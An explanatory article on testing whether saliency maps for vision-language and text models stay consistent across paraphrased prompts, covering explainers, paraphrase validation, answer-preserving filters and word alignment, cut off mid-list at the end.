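# Measuring whether a model's explanations stay the same when the prompt is reworded

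## Saliency maps, paraphrases and what consistency means

A saliency map is a list or grid of scores that show how much each part of an input mattered to one of a model's answers. It is also called an importance map or attribution map, and the method that produces it is called an explainer. Doctors, auditors and engineers use these maps to check what a model relied on. But people phrase the same question in many ways, and a map for one phrasing is of limited use if the next phrasing produces a different map. Consistency here means how similar the maps are across different wordings of the same prompt.

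A prompt is the text that a user or program sends to a model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a language model then computes a probability for every token that might come next. Some models also accept pictures. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder turns the picture into features and a projector converts these into visual tokens, which the language model receives alongside the text tokens. Each visual token corresponds roughly to one square patch of the picture. A saliency map can therefore score tokens, words, longer segments of a prompt or image patches. A unit is any part that receives a single score. The map explains a number called the target score, such as the log-probability of the answer "red".

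### How explainers make a map

Gradient methods measure how sensitive the target score is to each part of the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of an image classifier's score with respect to every pixel, so that a pixel ranks high if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot. This takes a single backward pass through the network, but it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small function that shows the trouble: the output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′ (a black image, say) and accumulates the gradients along the straight line to the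 real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline.

Attention maps use numbers that the model already computes. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, updates each token by mixing in information from other tokens, using weights that sum to one. An attention map presents those weights as scores. Each layer has several sets of weights, so making a map requires selecting or combining them. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) combined their transformer's weights across layers using a rule called attention rollout. A large weight does not necessarily have a large effect on the answer.

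Occlusion is the most direct approach. It removes or covers part of the input and checks how the answer changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with portions of a photograph. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), switches off many random combinations of words or image regions, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the samples closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses Shapley values from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the change in expected output when that part is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the parts. In practice there are far too many orders to compute, so SHAP approximates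 the average.

Two explainers can disagree even when both are working correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both inputs have a baseline of 0 and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley method splits it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. A consistency test therefore has to keep the explainer fixed and vary only the wording.

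### The bus example

In this example, a photograph of a red bus in a street is cut into eight patches, two rows of four, with the bus filling the middle four. One prompt is "What colour is the bus?" and the other is "Which colour does the bus have?" The model answers "red" to both. The scores below are invented, and each column adds up to 1.

| Patch | Content | "What colour is the bus?" | "Which colour does the bus have?" |
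| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | building | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | bus, upper left | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 3 | bus, upper right | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | sky | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 5 | pavement | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 6 | bus, lower left | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 7 | bus, lower right | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 8 | road | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Whether these count as the same explanation depends on how they are used. The four bus patches rank highest both times, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model relied on the bus. But the single most important patch is different, and the sky has moved from last place to fifth. The patches can be matched one to one because the photograph did not change, but the words of the two prompts can't, since "have" in the second has no obvious counterpart in the first.

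### Who wants to know

Hospitals are one obvious case. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, put reworded chest X-ray questions to nine models and found answer flip rates (how often rewording changes the answer) from 3% to 37%. These rates bear on whether a hospital should deploy a model at all. If the system also shows clinicians a saliency map, the hospital needs to know whether the highlighted region would have moved if a colleague had asked the same question in different words. Neely and colleagues describe a more modest use, in which a moderator reviewing an appeal against a removed post needs to find the passage that triggered the removal.

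When a language model has a long prompt, explanations are often used to decide which part of the prompt was responsible for the output. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, want auditors to be able to tell which instructions, retrieved documents or stored memories a model used, partly to catch prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. They warn that rewording an old instruction can change the scores while the output stays the same. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) scores the turns of a conversation by how much they contributed to a safety failure. When the user's turns were paraphrased, the new scores had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.419 with the old ones (1 means an identical ranking, 0 no relation). Agreement with the turns annotated as evidence also fell, from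 an F1 of 61.9 to 46.9 (F1 runs to 100 and penalises both missed turns and false alarms). Repairing a system on the basis of one such ranking is therefore risky.

### Consistency, faithfulness and plausibility

A consistent map can still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that are often confused: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to humans. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the scores would be unrelated to how the model works. A map with all its weight on the bus looks sensible, but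 it is unfaithful if the model answered "red" only because buses in its training data were usually red.

Checking a saliency map's faithfulness means changing the input. *Saliency-R1* (2026) deletes the top-scored pixels step by step and measures how far the likelihood of the model's original response falls, then adds the same pixels to a blank canvas and measures how far the likelihood recovers. A consistency score compares maps only with each other, not with the model's behavior.

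Attention maps from image-question models can be consistent and still wrong. Kang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, gives high attention to certain irrelevant patches, mostly in the background, and that these stay in the same places whether the word in question is "knife" or "cup". Blocking attention to those patches barely changed performance, while blocking the same number of random patches hurt it significantly. The researchers did not test paraphrases, but patches that keep their high weight from one word to the next would very likely keep it when the bus question is reworded. The attention maps for the two wordings would then agree closely, partly because both would highlight patches the model doesn't need, such as a piece of pavement.

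Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of consistency as evidence about faithfulness to an assumption in the literature that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explainer that gives different maps for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. They add that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since a proof would need a very large number of cases. Even the disproof seems unreliable to the extent that a model can reach the same answer through different reasoning.

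The word "consistency" has other meanings in this literature. Lundberg and Lee use it for the mathematical property that if a model changes so that part of the input contributes more, the score of that part must not go down. Neely and colleagues note that other researchers call explanations consistent when different explainers agree.

### Where the measurement came from

The practice began with image classifiers. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to a photograph that people could not see and that kept the predicted label the same but altered the saliency map as much as possible. They tested 512 correctly classified photographs with simple gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. Carefully designed changes altered the maps most, but random noise also changed them. When every pixel value moved up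 or down by 8, the original and new maps shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scored pixels. The overall shape of the maps stayed largely intact, so the overlap figure makes the change sound worse than it looked.

Ghorbani and colleagues compared maps using two measures that became standard. They chose Spearman's rank correlation because explainers rank the parts of an input, and top-k overlap because users often care only about the few highest scores. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued for the general principle that similar inputs should get similar explanations, but they used a different measure, the largest ratio of change in the map to change in the input among nearby inputs. In one of their examples, a classifier labelled two nearly indistinguishable photographs as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308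 and 0.7307, but the gradient maps were remarkably different.

Rank correlation entered language research for a different purpose. Jain and Wallace used it to test whether attention maps agree with maps from other explainers. Neely and colleagues report that several later papers treated such agreement as a sign of quality, a practice they argue against. By 2025, when Kiourti, Singh and colleagues reviewed the field in *Rethinking Robustness*, rank correlation and top-k overlap were common ways to test whether maps stay similar when the input changes. Jacovi and Goldberg say such tests are hard to apply to language because a word cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can. A paraphrase is a workable substitute, but it is a much larger change.

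### Three reasons why two maps differ

The explanation may have changed because the model worked differently on the two inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues interpreted their results this way, holding that the gradient map was correct for both photographs and that the network itself was fragile. For a small change δ to the input, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. In a linear model H is zero, so the map stays the same. In a deep network the score can curve sharply, so the map can change a great deal.

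It is less clear how often rewording has this effect. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored the contribution of each attention head (one of the parallel attention units within a layer) under nine rewordings of an object-identification prompt. The scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with those for the original prompt. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording never changed the main route from image to answer, but switching between multiple-choice and open questions did for recognition tasks. Both results concern coarse routing, and a model could keep the same route while using different image patches. The answer flips in *PSF-Med* show that rewording can also have a large effect.

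Or the explainer may be noisy. LIME works from random samples, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats that sampling as a source of uncertainty in the map. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) cites work in which repeated LIME runs gave inconsistent explanations. With such an explainer, the bus maps could differ even if both prompts were identical.

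Finally, the paraphrase may have changed the meaning. Sadanandan and Behzadan instructed GPT-4 to preserve clinical meaning when it reworded their questions, but a second model, acting as judge, still rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation. Smaller shifts are easier to miss. "Which colour does the bus have?" could suggest a choice from a list, and "What colour is the bus painted?" arguably excludes the advertisement on its side. Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to evaluate explainers by experiment. They could not think of a test that separated the effects of altered data from faults in the model or the explainer.

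## Choosing paraphrases and keeping the answer fixed

A consistency test begins with pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. Only the wording of the question should differ within a pair, so the picture, the answering instructions and any list of answer options have to stay the same. It is hard to find wordings that differ enough to be a real test but still ask exactly the same thing.

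### Ways to make a paraphrase

The simplest paraphrase replaces a word with a synonym. In *PSF-Med*, for example, Sadanandan and Behzadan replace "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung". But a synonym can also name something else. A reader could take "collapsed lung" to mean either pneumothorax, which is air trapped outside the lung, or atelectasis, which is a loss of air from the lung tissue itself. Another example in the paper replaces "atelectasis" with "lung collapse".

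Changing the syntax means keeping most of the words and rearranging them, for instance by moving a clause. Reordering words can change the meaning, however. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists "In what direction is Chile from Peru?" and "In what direction is Peru from Chile?" as opposites, even though they use exactly the same words.

Back-translation translates the question into another language and back. The German for "What colour is the bus?" is "Welche Farbe hat der Bus?", which translates literally as "Which colour does the bus have?", the second wording in the bus example. This method takes little effort but gives the tester little control over what changes. It may leave the original sentence unchanged, or replace a technical term with a vaguer everyday one.

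Templates are fixed sentences with slots for object names. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* uses "Where is the {A} in relation to the {B}?" alongside variants such as "State the position of the {A} relative to the {B}." A person can check four templates once and then apply them to thousands of pictures, but the result then depends on only four sentences. Templates also don't fit questions written individually for each picture, so the study has no paraphrases for its object-recognition questions about photographs.

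Having a language model write the paraphrases is the most flexible method and the easiest to get subtly wrong. Schmalfuss and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to shorten questions without changing their meaning, but one example in their instructions shortens "Which cloud is whiter?" to "Which cloud?", which omits the property to compare. Listing what must not change helps. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which uses a language model to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not, had a different model reword the instructions while preserving every field name, allowed value, numeric threshold and rule. Even so, only 84% to 89% of the labels stayed the same. Using a separate model is sensible because a model that rewords its own prompts may favour wordings that it already treats alike.

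These methods also differ in how much they change the original wording. *Sentence Smith* (2025) compares two existing collections of paraphrases and finds an average word overlap of 0.9 in one and 0.4 in the other, which ChatGPT wrote. A model could look very consistent on the first collection and much less so on the second.

How often the answer changes also depends on the type of rewording. In *PSF-Med*, the answer changed 6% to 8% of the time after synonym swaps, 10% to 15% after changes in syntax, and 25% to 35% after small changes in framing, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" Sadanandan and Behzadan note that the gap between types of paraphrase is larger than the gap between most models. A test should record the type of each pair and report results by type. Otherwise, a set full of synonym swaps will make almost any model look stable.

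### Checking that the meaning is the same

The similar-sounding questions "Is there a mass?" and "Could this be a nodule?" can have different correct answers, so the pair does not belong in the test. Sadanandan and Behzadan use them to show how a model might answer differently about an ambiguous shadow on an X-ray. Radiologists call a rounded spot in the lung a nodule if it is up to 3 cm across and a mass if it is larger, so for a 1 cm spot the correct answers are no and yes. The second question is also only about possibility, and the word "this" implies that there is something to point at. A model that changes its answer, or its saliency map, between the two questions may be behaving correctly.

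Human raters can check whether paraphrases keep the same meaning. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Vietnamese Sentence Paraphrases* (2025) used three annotators per pair and kept the pairs that at least two approved. Majority voting works for everyday sentences, but most people would probably accept the mass and nodule pair, so a single radiologist who rejected it would be outvoted.

Raters should also check whether a rewritten question still refers to the same object. Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, asked raters this separately from whether the question still had the correct answer. In their example of a failure, "What color is the cake?" is rewritten as "Is the candy purple?" Both questions can have correct answers, but they concern different parts of the picture. In samples of 100, the object stayed the same 95% to 97% of the time. Checking the object is especially important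 for saliency maps, because a map should shift when the question is about a different object.

Embedding similarity takes much less work. A model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists is close to 1 when the sentences are alike. For *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan chose a threshold of 0.90 after inspecting 100 pairs. This catches rewrites that change the topic, but not small differences that change a question's meaning. In their set, pairs that changed a model's answer had an average similarity of 0.966, and those that didn't had 0.969. They also needed a separate rule for phrases such as "rule out", because answering yes to "Is there X?" and no to "Can X be ruled out?" is consistent. The mass and nodule questions would probably score high too, since both are short questions about spots in the lung. Raising the threshold isn't a good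 remedy, because it removes more of the legitimate paraphrases that are hard for models.

A language model can also give a high similarity rating to a paraphrase that changes the answer. The rating prompt in *PTEB* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 5, on which a score between 3.1 and 4.0 means "Very similar with minor differences". The difference between a mass and a nodule is minor in that sense, but it changes the answer.

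Entailment is a stricter standard. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The check has to run in both directions, because a one-way check would accept a broader question. For example, an X-ray that shows a mass also shows an abnormal spot, but an abnormal spot need not be a mass. The judge for *PSF-Med*, GPT-5-mini, keeps a pair only if both questions would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible chest X-ray. Applied correctly, this rule rejects the mass and nodule pair, because the 1 cm spot is a counterexample, but the judge may miss it. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the judge on 458 of 500 pairs. This is some evidence that the judgments are right, although two models can make the same mistake.

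The *PSF-Med* judge rejected nearly all of the rewordings that used negation, yet the breakdown of the filtered set lists 16,714 pairs, or 18%, as "negation pattern". Most of these are probably harmless changes of framing with a misleading label. Anyone reusing the set should read a sample of these pairs first.

### Rewording the question or changing the task

Schmalfuss and colleagues distinguish reformulations, which should not change the answer, from semantic changes, which should. They apply both kinds of change to text and pictures. Blurring, brightening or rotating a picture is a reformulation, while swapping the two pictures in a comparison is a semantic change. They tested 22 models on seven datasets, six of which ask the model to choose between two pictures. The table gives their text variations of "Which animal has longer fur?" The percentages are averages over the six two-picture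 datasets, converted from the paper's scores, which set chance to zero.

| Variation | Example | Should the answer change? | Model gave the same answer as before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | State which animal has longer fur. | No | 88% |
| Shorter | Which fur is longer? | No | 86% |
| Longer | In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur? | No | 80% |
| Negation | Which animal has not longer fur? | Yes | 30% |
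| "Less" for "more" | Which animal has less long fur? | Yes | 38% |
| Antonym | Which animal has shorter fur? | Yes | 43% |

The bottom row shows that an unchanged answer does not mean the question's meaning stayed the same. If antonym questions were mistakenly included in a set of paraphrases, about 43% of them would pass a check on the answer alone, and in every one of those pairs the model would have got one of the two questions wrong. Anyone building a saliency test therefore has to check the meaning before checking the answer.

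Some studies use "phrasing" for much larger changes. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, call their benchmark phrasing-controlled because it includes several questions about each picture. The questions are deliberately harder than the originals, and the hardest kind averages 1.31 on a 1-to-5 scale of similarity to them. Accuracy for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 69.3% to 42.0% on that kind. The benchmark is useful for studying whether models rely on the image, but of little use for studying paraphrase.

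Changing the form of a question is a less obvious case. "What colour is the bus?" and "Is the bus red?" concern the same fact, and many benchmarks use whichever form is more convenient. Fan and colleagues used attention rollout on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice versions of 10,000 questions about everyday photographs. The share of attention inside the box around the relevant object was 19% for open-ended questions, about 12% for yes/no questions and about 13% for multiple choice. When they pushed attention back towards the object, accuracy on the yes/no and multiple-choice versions rose by about 1.3 percentage points, so the shift has a small effect on the answers.

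Fan and colleagues also report that changing the question itself shifted attention about three times as much as changing the instruction after it, such as "Answer with Yes or No". Their example of a changed question pairs "How many dogs are there?" with "Is there a dog?", which ask for different information, so some of the threefold difference may come from the change in meaning rather than the change in wording.

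The instruction can still matter a great deal. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* tests whether a model reads its answer directly from the image tokens or from the question's words after they have taken in information from the image. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two pictures with the same question but different correct answers. They then overwrote the question words' internal states in one run with those from the other. If the answer switched to match the other picture, the model was reading from the words.

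For questions about how two objects relate in simple drawings, the answer followed the overwritten words 98.0% of the time with the original wording and 86.5% to 97.0% of the time with three paraphrases. For questions about the position of a single object in such drawings, the answer never followed the overwritten words under any of the four wordings. The dominant pathway for each type of question stayed the same across wordings, although the drop to 86.5% suggests that a paraphrase changes the pathway in a minority of cases.

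Changing the answer format had a bigger effect on object recognition. The model read directly from the image when the prompt ended with "Answer with a single word", but information began to flow through the words when the prompt ended with a list of options. The other two tasks kept their dominant pathway. Accuracy on the drawings was 100% with both formats, so checking the answers alone would not have revealed the change in pathway.

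Text-only models provide similar evidence. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces a model's circuits, the internal connections it relies on most, when it rates a piece of text. On one task, the circuits before and after the instruction was reworded overlapped by 74.9%, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit. Circuits traced on two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65% to 70%, so rewording the instruction for that task changed the circuits no more than using different examples did.

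A paraphrase test should keep the form of the question and the answer instructions fixed. Comparing "What colour is the bus?" with "Is the bus red?" is a reasonable experiment, but its result should be reported separately from the paraphrase result.

### Comparing maps only when the answer is the same

A saliency map explains one answer. If a model answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other, the two maps explain different decisions, and we have no reason to expect them to match. The usual solution is to compare maps only on answer-preserving pairs, where the model gives the same answer to both wordings.

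The clearest statement of the rule comes from work on images. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rotate, shift, brighten, compress or add noise to a picture and keep the pair only if the classifier's top class stays the same. For a picture x, a changed version τ(x) and a classifier f, the retained set is

D_τ = {(x, τ(x)) : argmax f(x) = argmax f(τ(x))}

The retention rate is the fraction of the starting pairs that remain in this set. For paraphrases, the picture stays fixed and two wordings replace x and τ(x). Even on the retained pairs, a changed map doesn't by itself prove that the explainer is wrong.

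Before applying the rule, testers have to decide what counts as the same answer. This is easy for a classifier but harder for a model that writes sentences. Sadanandan and Behzadan sorted responses into yes and no by keywords and discarded those they couldn't classify, such as "Yes, there is no pneumothorax". This removed 3.2% to 8.7% of responses, depending on the model. The discarded share belongs in the report alongside the retention rate.

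The retention rate is the share of the original test that the consistency score covers. A score of 0.9 on 95% of the pairs is a much broader result than the same score on 10%. The answer flip rates in *PSF-Med* imply that the filter would keep between 63% and 97% of pairs, depending on the model. The retention rate also depends on whether the test counts pairs or questions. For MedGemma-4B, a medical model, at least one paraphrase changed the answer for 12.4% of questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% of questions with five. A test that drops a question whenever any paraphrase changes the answer will therefore keep fewer questions as it adds paraphrases, even if the model is no less stable.

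The retention rates in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* need care because two sets of averages appear to conflict. Both supposedly cover the same experiments with equal weight, so their means should match. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's averages by type of change are 34.5% for noise, 30.9% for rotation, and 1% or less for compression, brightening and shifting, with a mean of 13.5%. Their averages by dataset are 63.3% for ImageNet, 28.9% for COCO and 11.5% for CIFAR-10, with a mean of 34.6%.

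The averages by dataset and by type of change can't both be right, because even the highest rates listed for the five types of change average only 41%, so no dataset could have reached 63.3%. If ImageNet counts as zero, however, the mean by dataset also becomes 13.5%. Most likely, the averages by type of change left out the ImageNet results but still divided by three datasets, which would make them too low. The rates on the other two datasets are also low because the researchers did not fine-tune the classifiers for them. For CIFAR-10, the classifiers still had to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and a change in the top class means less when none of the available classes really fits.

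### Keeping the probability close as well

A model can give the same answer with very different confidence. Suppose it gives "red" a probability of 0.95 for one wording of the bus question and 0.55 for the other. The pair passes the filter, but the model came close to giving a different answer for the second wording, so the maps may well differ. A stricter rule also requires the two probabilities to differ by at most ε. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention this option but did not test it, partly because it requires choosing a threshold.

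For yes/no questions, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) defines the margin as m = log p(yes) − log p(no). A positive margin means that the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". The difference between the margins for two wordings, |m − m′|, measures how far the model shifted between "yes" and "no", even if its answer stayed the same. On 158 questions, MedGemma-4B changed its answer 14.6% of the time, and its margin moved by 1.63 on average. In an extreme case, the margin was 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?", so the probability of "yes" fell from near certainty to about 35%.

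The choice between margins and probabilities affects which pairs are kept. If only "yes" and "no" are possible, a fall in the margin from 8 to 4 lowers the probability of "yes" by less than 0.02, so a rule based on probability would usually keep the pair, while a rule that allows the margin to move by at most 2 would drop it. It is best to use the scale of the target score that the maps explain, and to report results for several values of ε, including no limit. If the consistency score rises steadily as ε shrinks, changes in confidence probably account for some of the differences between maps.

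### What the filter leaves out

The filter removes pairs on which the model was unsure or the wording was awkward, so the remaining pairs are easier than the original test. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, of which 60 show a bus in daylight and 40 show one at dusk, when its colour is hard to make out. Model A gives the same answer to both wordings for all 60 daylight pairs and changes its answer for all 40 dusk pairs. Model B keeps its answer for all 60 daylight pairs and 30 of the dusk pairs. The correlations below are invented.

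| | Pairs kept | Mean correlation, daylight | Mean correlation, dusk | Mean over all kept pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 0.85 | none kept | 0.85 |
| Model B | 90 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The two models are equally consistent on the 60 pairs that the filter kept for both. Model A's average is higher, 0.85 against 0.75, only because the filter removed all its hard cases. We can say only that model A's maps had a mean correlation of 0.85 on the 60% of pairs where its answer stayed the same, and the test doesn't support any claim about buses at dusk.

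There are signs of the same problem in real data. In 200 X-rays on which radiologists had marked the abnormality, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the model put 41% less attention on the marked area when its answer changed than when it stayed the same. Filtering out changed answers would discard many cases of poorly placed attention, so the remaining maps would look better than the model's typical map. Schmalfuss and colleagues found a similar effect with a filter unrelated to answers. They kept only questions for which they could find a suitable replacement picture, which left 12% of one dataset and 15% of another. One model's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 86.1% on the first and from 77.7% to 92.5% on the second, because the filter had dropped rare, difficult questions. On their other four datasets, accuracy barely changed.

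Comparing models only on the pairs that all of them kept is fairer, but it can shrink the test considerably. In *PSF-Med*, models mostly changed their answers on different questions, with a mean correlation of just 0.07 between models. If two models each keep 60% of the pairs and their changes are unrelated, they will share only about 36% of all pairs. It is therefore worth reporting both the score on the shared pairs and each model's score on its own, with retention broken down by type of paraphrase and, where possible, by difficulty. A poor model can also have a high retention rate. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained a model purely to be consistent, it answered "Yes" to every question, so the filter would have kept every pair.

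## Producing maps that can be compared

A correlation requires two lists of equal length whose entries correspond, so the third score in one map must belong to the same thing as the third score in the other. This gets harder the more of the prompt the paraphrase changes. Both maps also need the same settings, because a difference in settings can lower the correlation as much as a paraphrase does.

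### When the image or document stays the same

When the picture stays the same, as in the bus example, the tester compares the patch scores and leaves out the words of the question. This also works for a fixed document scored sentence by sentence.

Even in this easy case, the order of the prompt can make two maps match when the questions differ. In most vision-language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so if the image comes first, the model computes the image tokens' internal states without any information from the question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by asking Qwen3-VL-8B two questions about a photograph of a living room with football on the television and a sleeping cat: which sport was on, and what the cat was doing. With the image first, the image tokens' states for the two questions had a cosine similarity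 of 1.000 at every layer. The researchers also converted each patch's state into probabilities for words such as "cat", and the resulting maps were bit-for-bit identical.

A consistency test on such maps would give a perfect score to any two questions, even ones about different objects. The problem is easy to run into because most model cards recommend putting the image first, but it only affects maps built from the image tokens' states. The answer comes after both the image and the question, so gradients of the answer's score, attention from the answer position and occlusion can all change with the wording. A simple check is to run the explainer on one picture with two unrelated questions. If the maps are identical, the explainer can't measure the effect of wording.

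Moving the question to the front is a poor solution, so a test should keep the order that the real system uses. The move lowered the cosine similarity to 0.825 at the last layer, but at least 92% of the change was common to both questions. Maps of how far each patch's state had moved still had a correlation of 0.98, although one question was about the television and the other about the cat. This is only one picture, but it suggests that such maps mostly reflect the presence of a question rather than its content. The new order also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 35.1% to 27.0% on NaturalBench, which counts a group of four related image-question pairs as correct only if all four answers are right.

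Maps of attention from the answer position to the image would be easy to compare across wordings, but they have a different weakness. The model tested by Abhinandan and colleagues could evidently do without this attention. They blocked it at every layer on 250 yes/no pairs. With the question last, accuracy did not change, whereas blocking attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Information about the image presumably reached the answer through the tokens in between.

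### When part of the prompt is shared

In many prompts, the paraphrase changes only the question and leaves long instructions, a retrieved document or a list of answer options unchanged. The tester can then compare the scores of the shared tokens and separately report how much of the total score falls on the reworded part. Both measurements are necessary because, if the question's share rises from 20% to 60%, the document's sentences may keep their ranking even though the document as a whole matters much less.

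Tokens that appear in both prompts have to be matched by the token itself rather than by position. Adding "Please" to the start of a prompt moves every later token by one place, so identifying the top word by its position, as at least one published test does, can show a change even when the top word is the same.

Another option is to combine tokens into larger sections that exist in both prompts. For multiple-choice questions, *XU-RS* (2026) adds up the sizes of the token scores in each of six sections: the question, the four options and the "Answer:" prefix. It then converts the sums into shares of the total and compares both their order and their size. It does this to check that repeated calculations agree, requiring a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 between section rankings and a median difference between shares of at most 0.02. The same procedure would work for paraphrases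 that keep the format, because they contain the same six sections.

Summing token scores favours long sections, though. Ten tokens with a score of 0.02 each add up to 0.20, while a wordier version with twenty such tokens gets 0.40. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but lowers the score when a paraphrase adds a few harmless filler words. If the lengths differ a lot, both the sum and the average are worth reporting.

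### When every word may change

If the whole text is reworded, the tester first has to work out which words correspond. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) calls this monolingual word alignment and describes a tool that links identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms and finally paraphrases. *Distilling Monolingual and Crosslingual Word-in-Context Representations* (2024) uses a simpler rule that links two words only if each is the other's most similar word, as measured by their embeddings. This rule produces only one-to-one links, so it can't fully align the bus questions, where "is" corresponds to "does" and "have" together.

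Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, give a complete procedure for an extreme case, in which the paraphrase is a translation. Their multilingual models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers made one map for the English text and one for its Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French translation, and an alignment tool linked the words. Each English word k then received the sum of the scores w of all the foreign words linked to it:

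w̄ₖ = Σ wⱼ, over all words j linked to k

In their example, "8pm" receives the score of the German "20" plus that of "Uhr". The final step is to compute the Spearman correlation between these sums and the English words' own scores. *X-PARADE* (2023) later used the same summing rule to transfer scores from a translation back to the original text. In the bus example, the rule would give "is" the combined score of "does" and "have".

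Before aligning words, the tester has to combine the scores of the tokens that make up each word, using the same rule for both prompts. Suppose the software splits "pneumothorax" into three tokens with scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08. The word's score is 0.30 if we add them, 0.12 if we take the highest and 0.10 if we take the mean. Adding is the natural choice for integrated gradients and SHAP, whose scores are meant to add up to a change in the output. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* takes the highest score, which stops a word from ranking high just because it has many tokens.

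Some words in one wording have no counterpart in the other. In *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*, Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023) report that 63.8% of words are unmatched in one set of sentence pairs. Those pairs were built to test whether one sentence follows from the other, so true paraphrases should have a much lower rate. The researchers treat alignment as a transport problem. Each word holds some mass, and an algorithm moves the mass from one sentence to the other, keeping the total difference between matched words as small as possible. The strict version moves all the mass, which tends to match every word, while relaxed versions can leave some words unmatched. Their software, OTAlign, is public.

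To discourage links between distant positions, this method adds a penalty of κ(i/n − j/m)² for linking word i of n to word j of m. But changing a sentence from active to passive moves words a long way. In the pair below, "driver" is word 2 of 5 in one sentence and word 7 of 7 in the other, so the correct link gets a penalty of 0.36κ. For this reason, κ should be small when testing reordered sentences.

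Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The driver cleaned the bus" and then asks whether the bus is dirty. The paraphrase changes the sentence to "The bus was cleaned by the driver" and keeps the question the same. The scores are invented and add up to 1 for each sentence.

| Active | Score | Passive | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The (driver) | 0.04 | the (driver) | 0.03 |
| driver | 0.16 | driver | 0.10 |
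| cleaned | 0.44 | cleaned | 0.32 |
| the (bus) | 0.06 | The (bus) | 0.05 |
| bus | 0.30 | bus | 0.26 |
| no match | | was | 0.16 |
| no match | | by | 0.08 |

An aligner can make mistakes even on this pair. One that uses only spelling and word order would link the first "The" in each sentence, although one goes with "driver" and the other with "bus".

The correlation depends on what we do with "was" and "by":

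- If we drop them, the other five words have the same order in both maps and the Spearman correlation is 1.00. But this ignores 24% of the passive sentence's total score.
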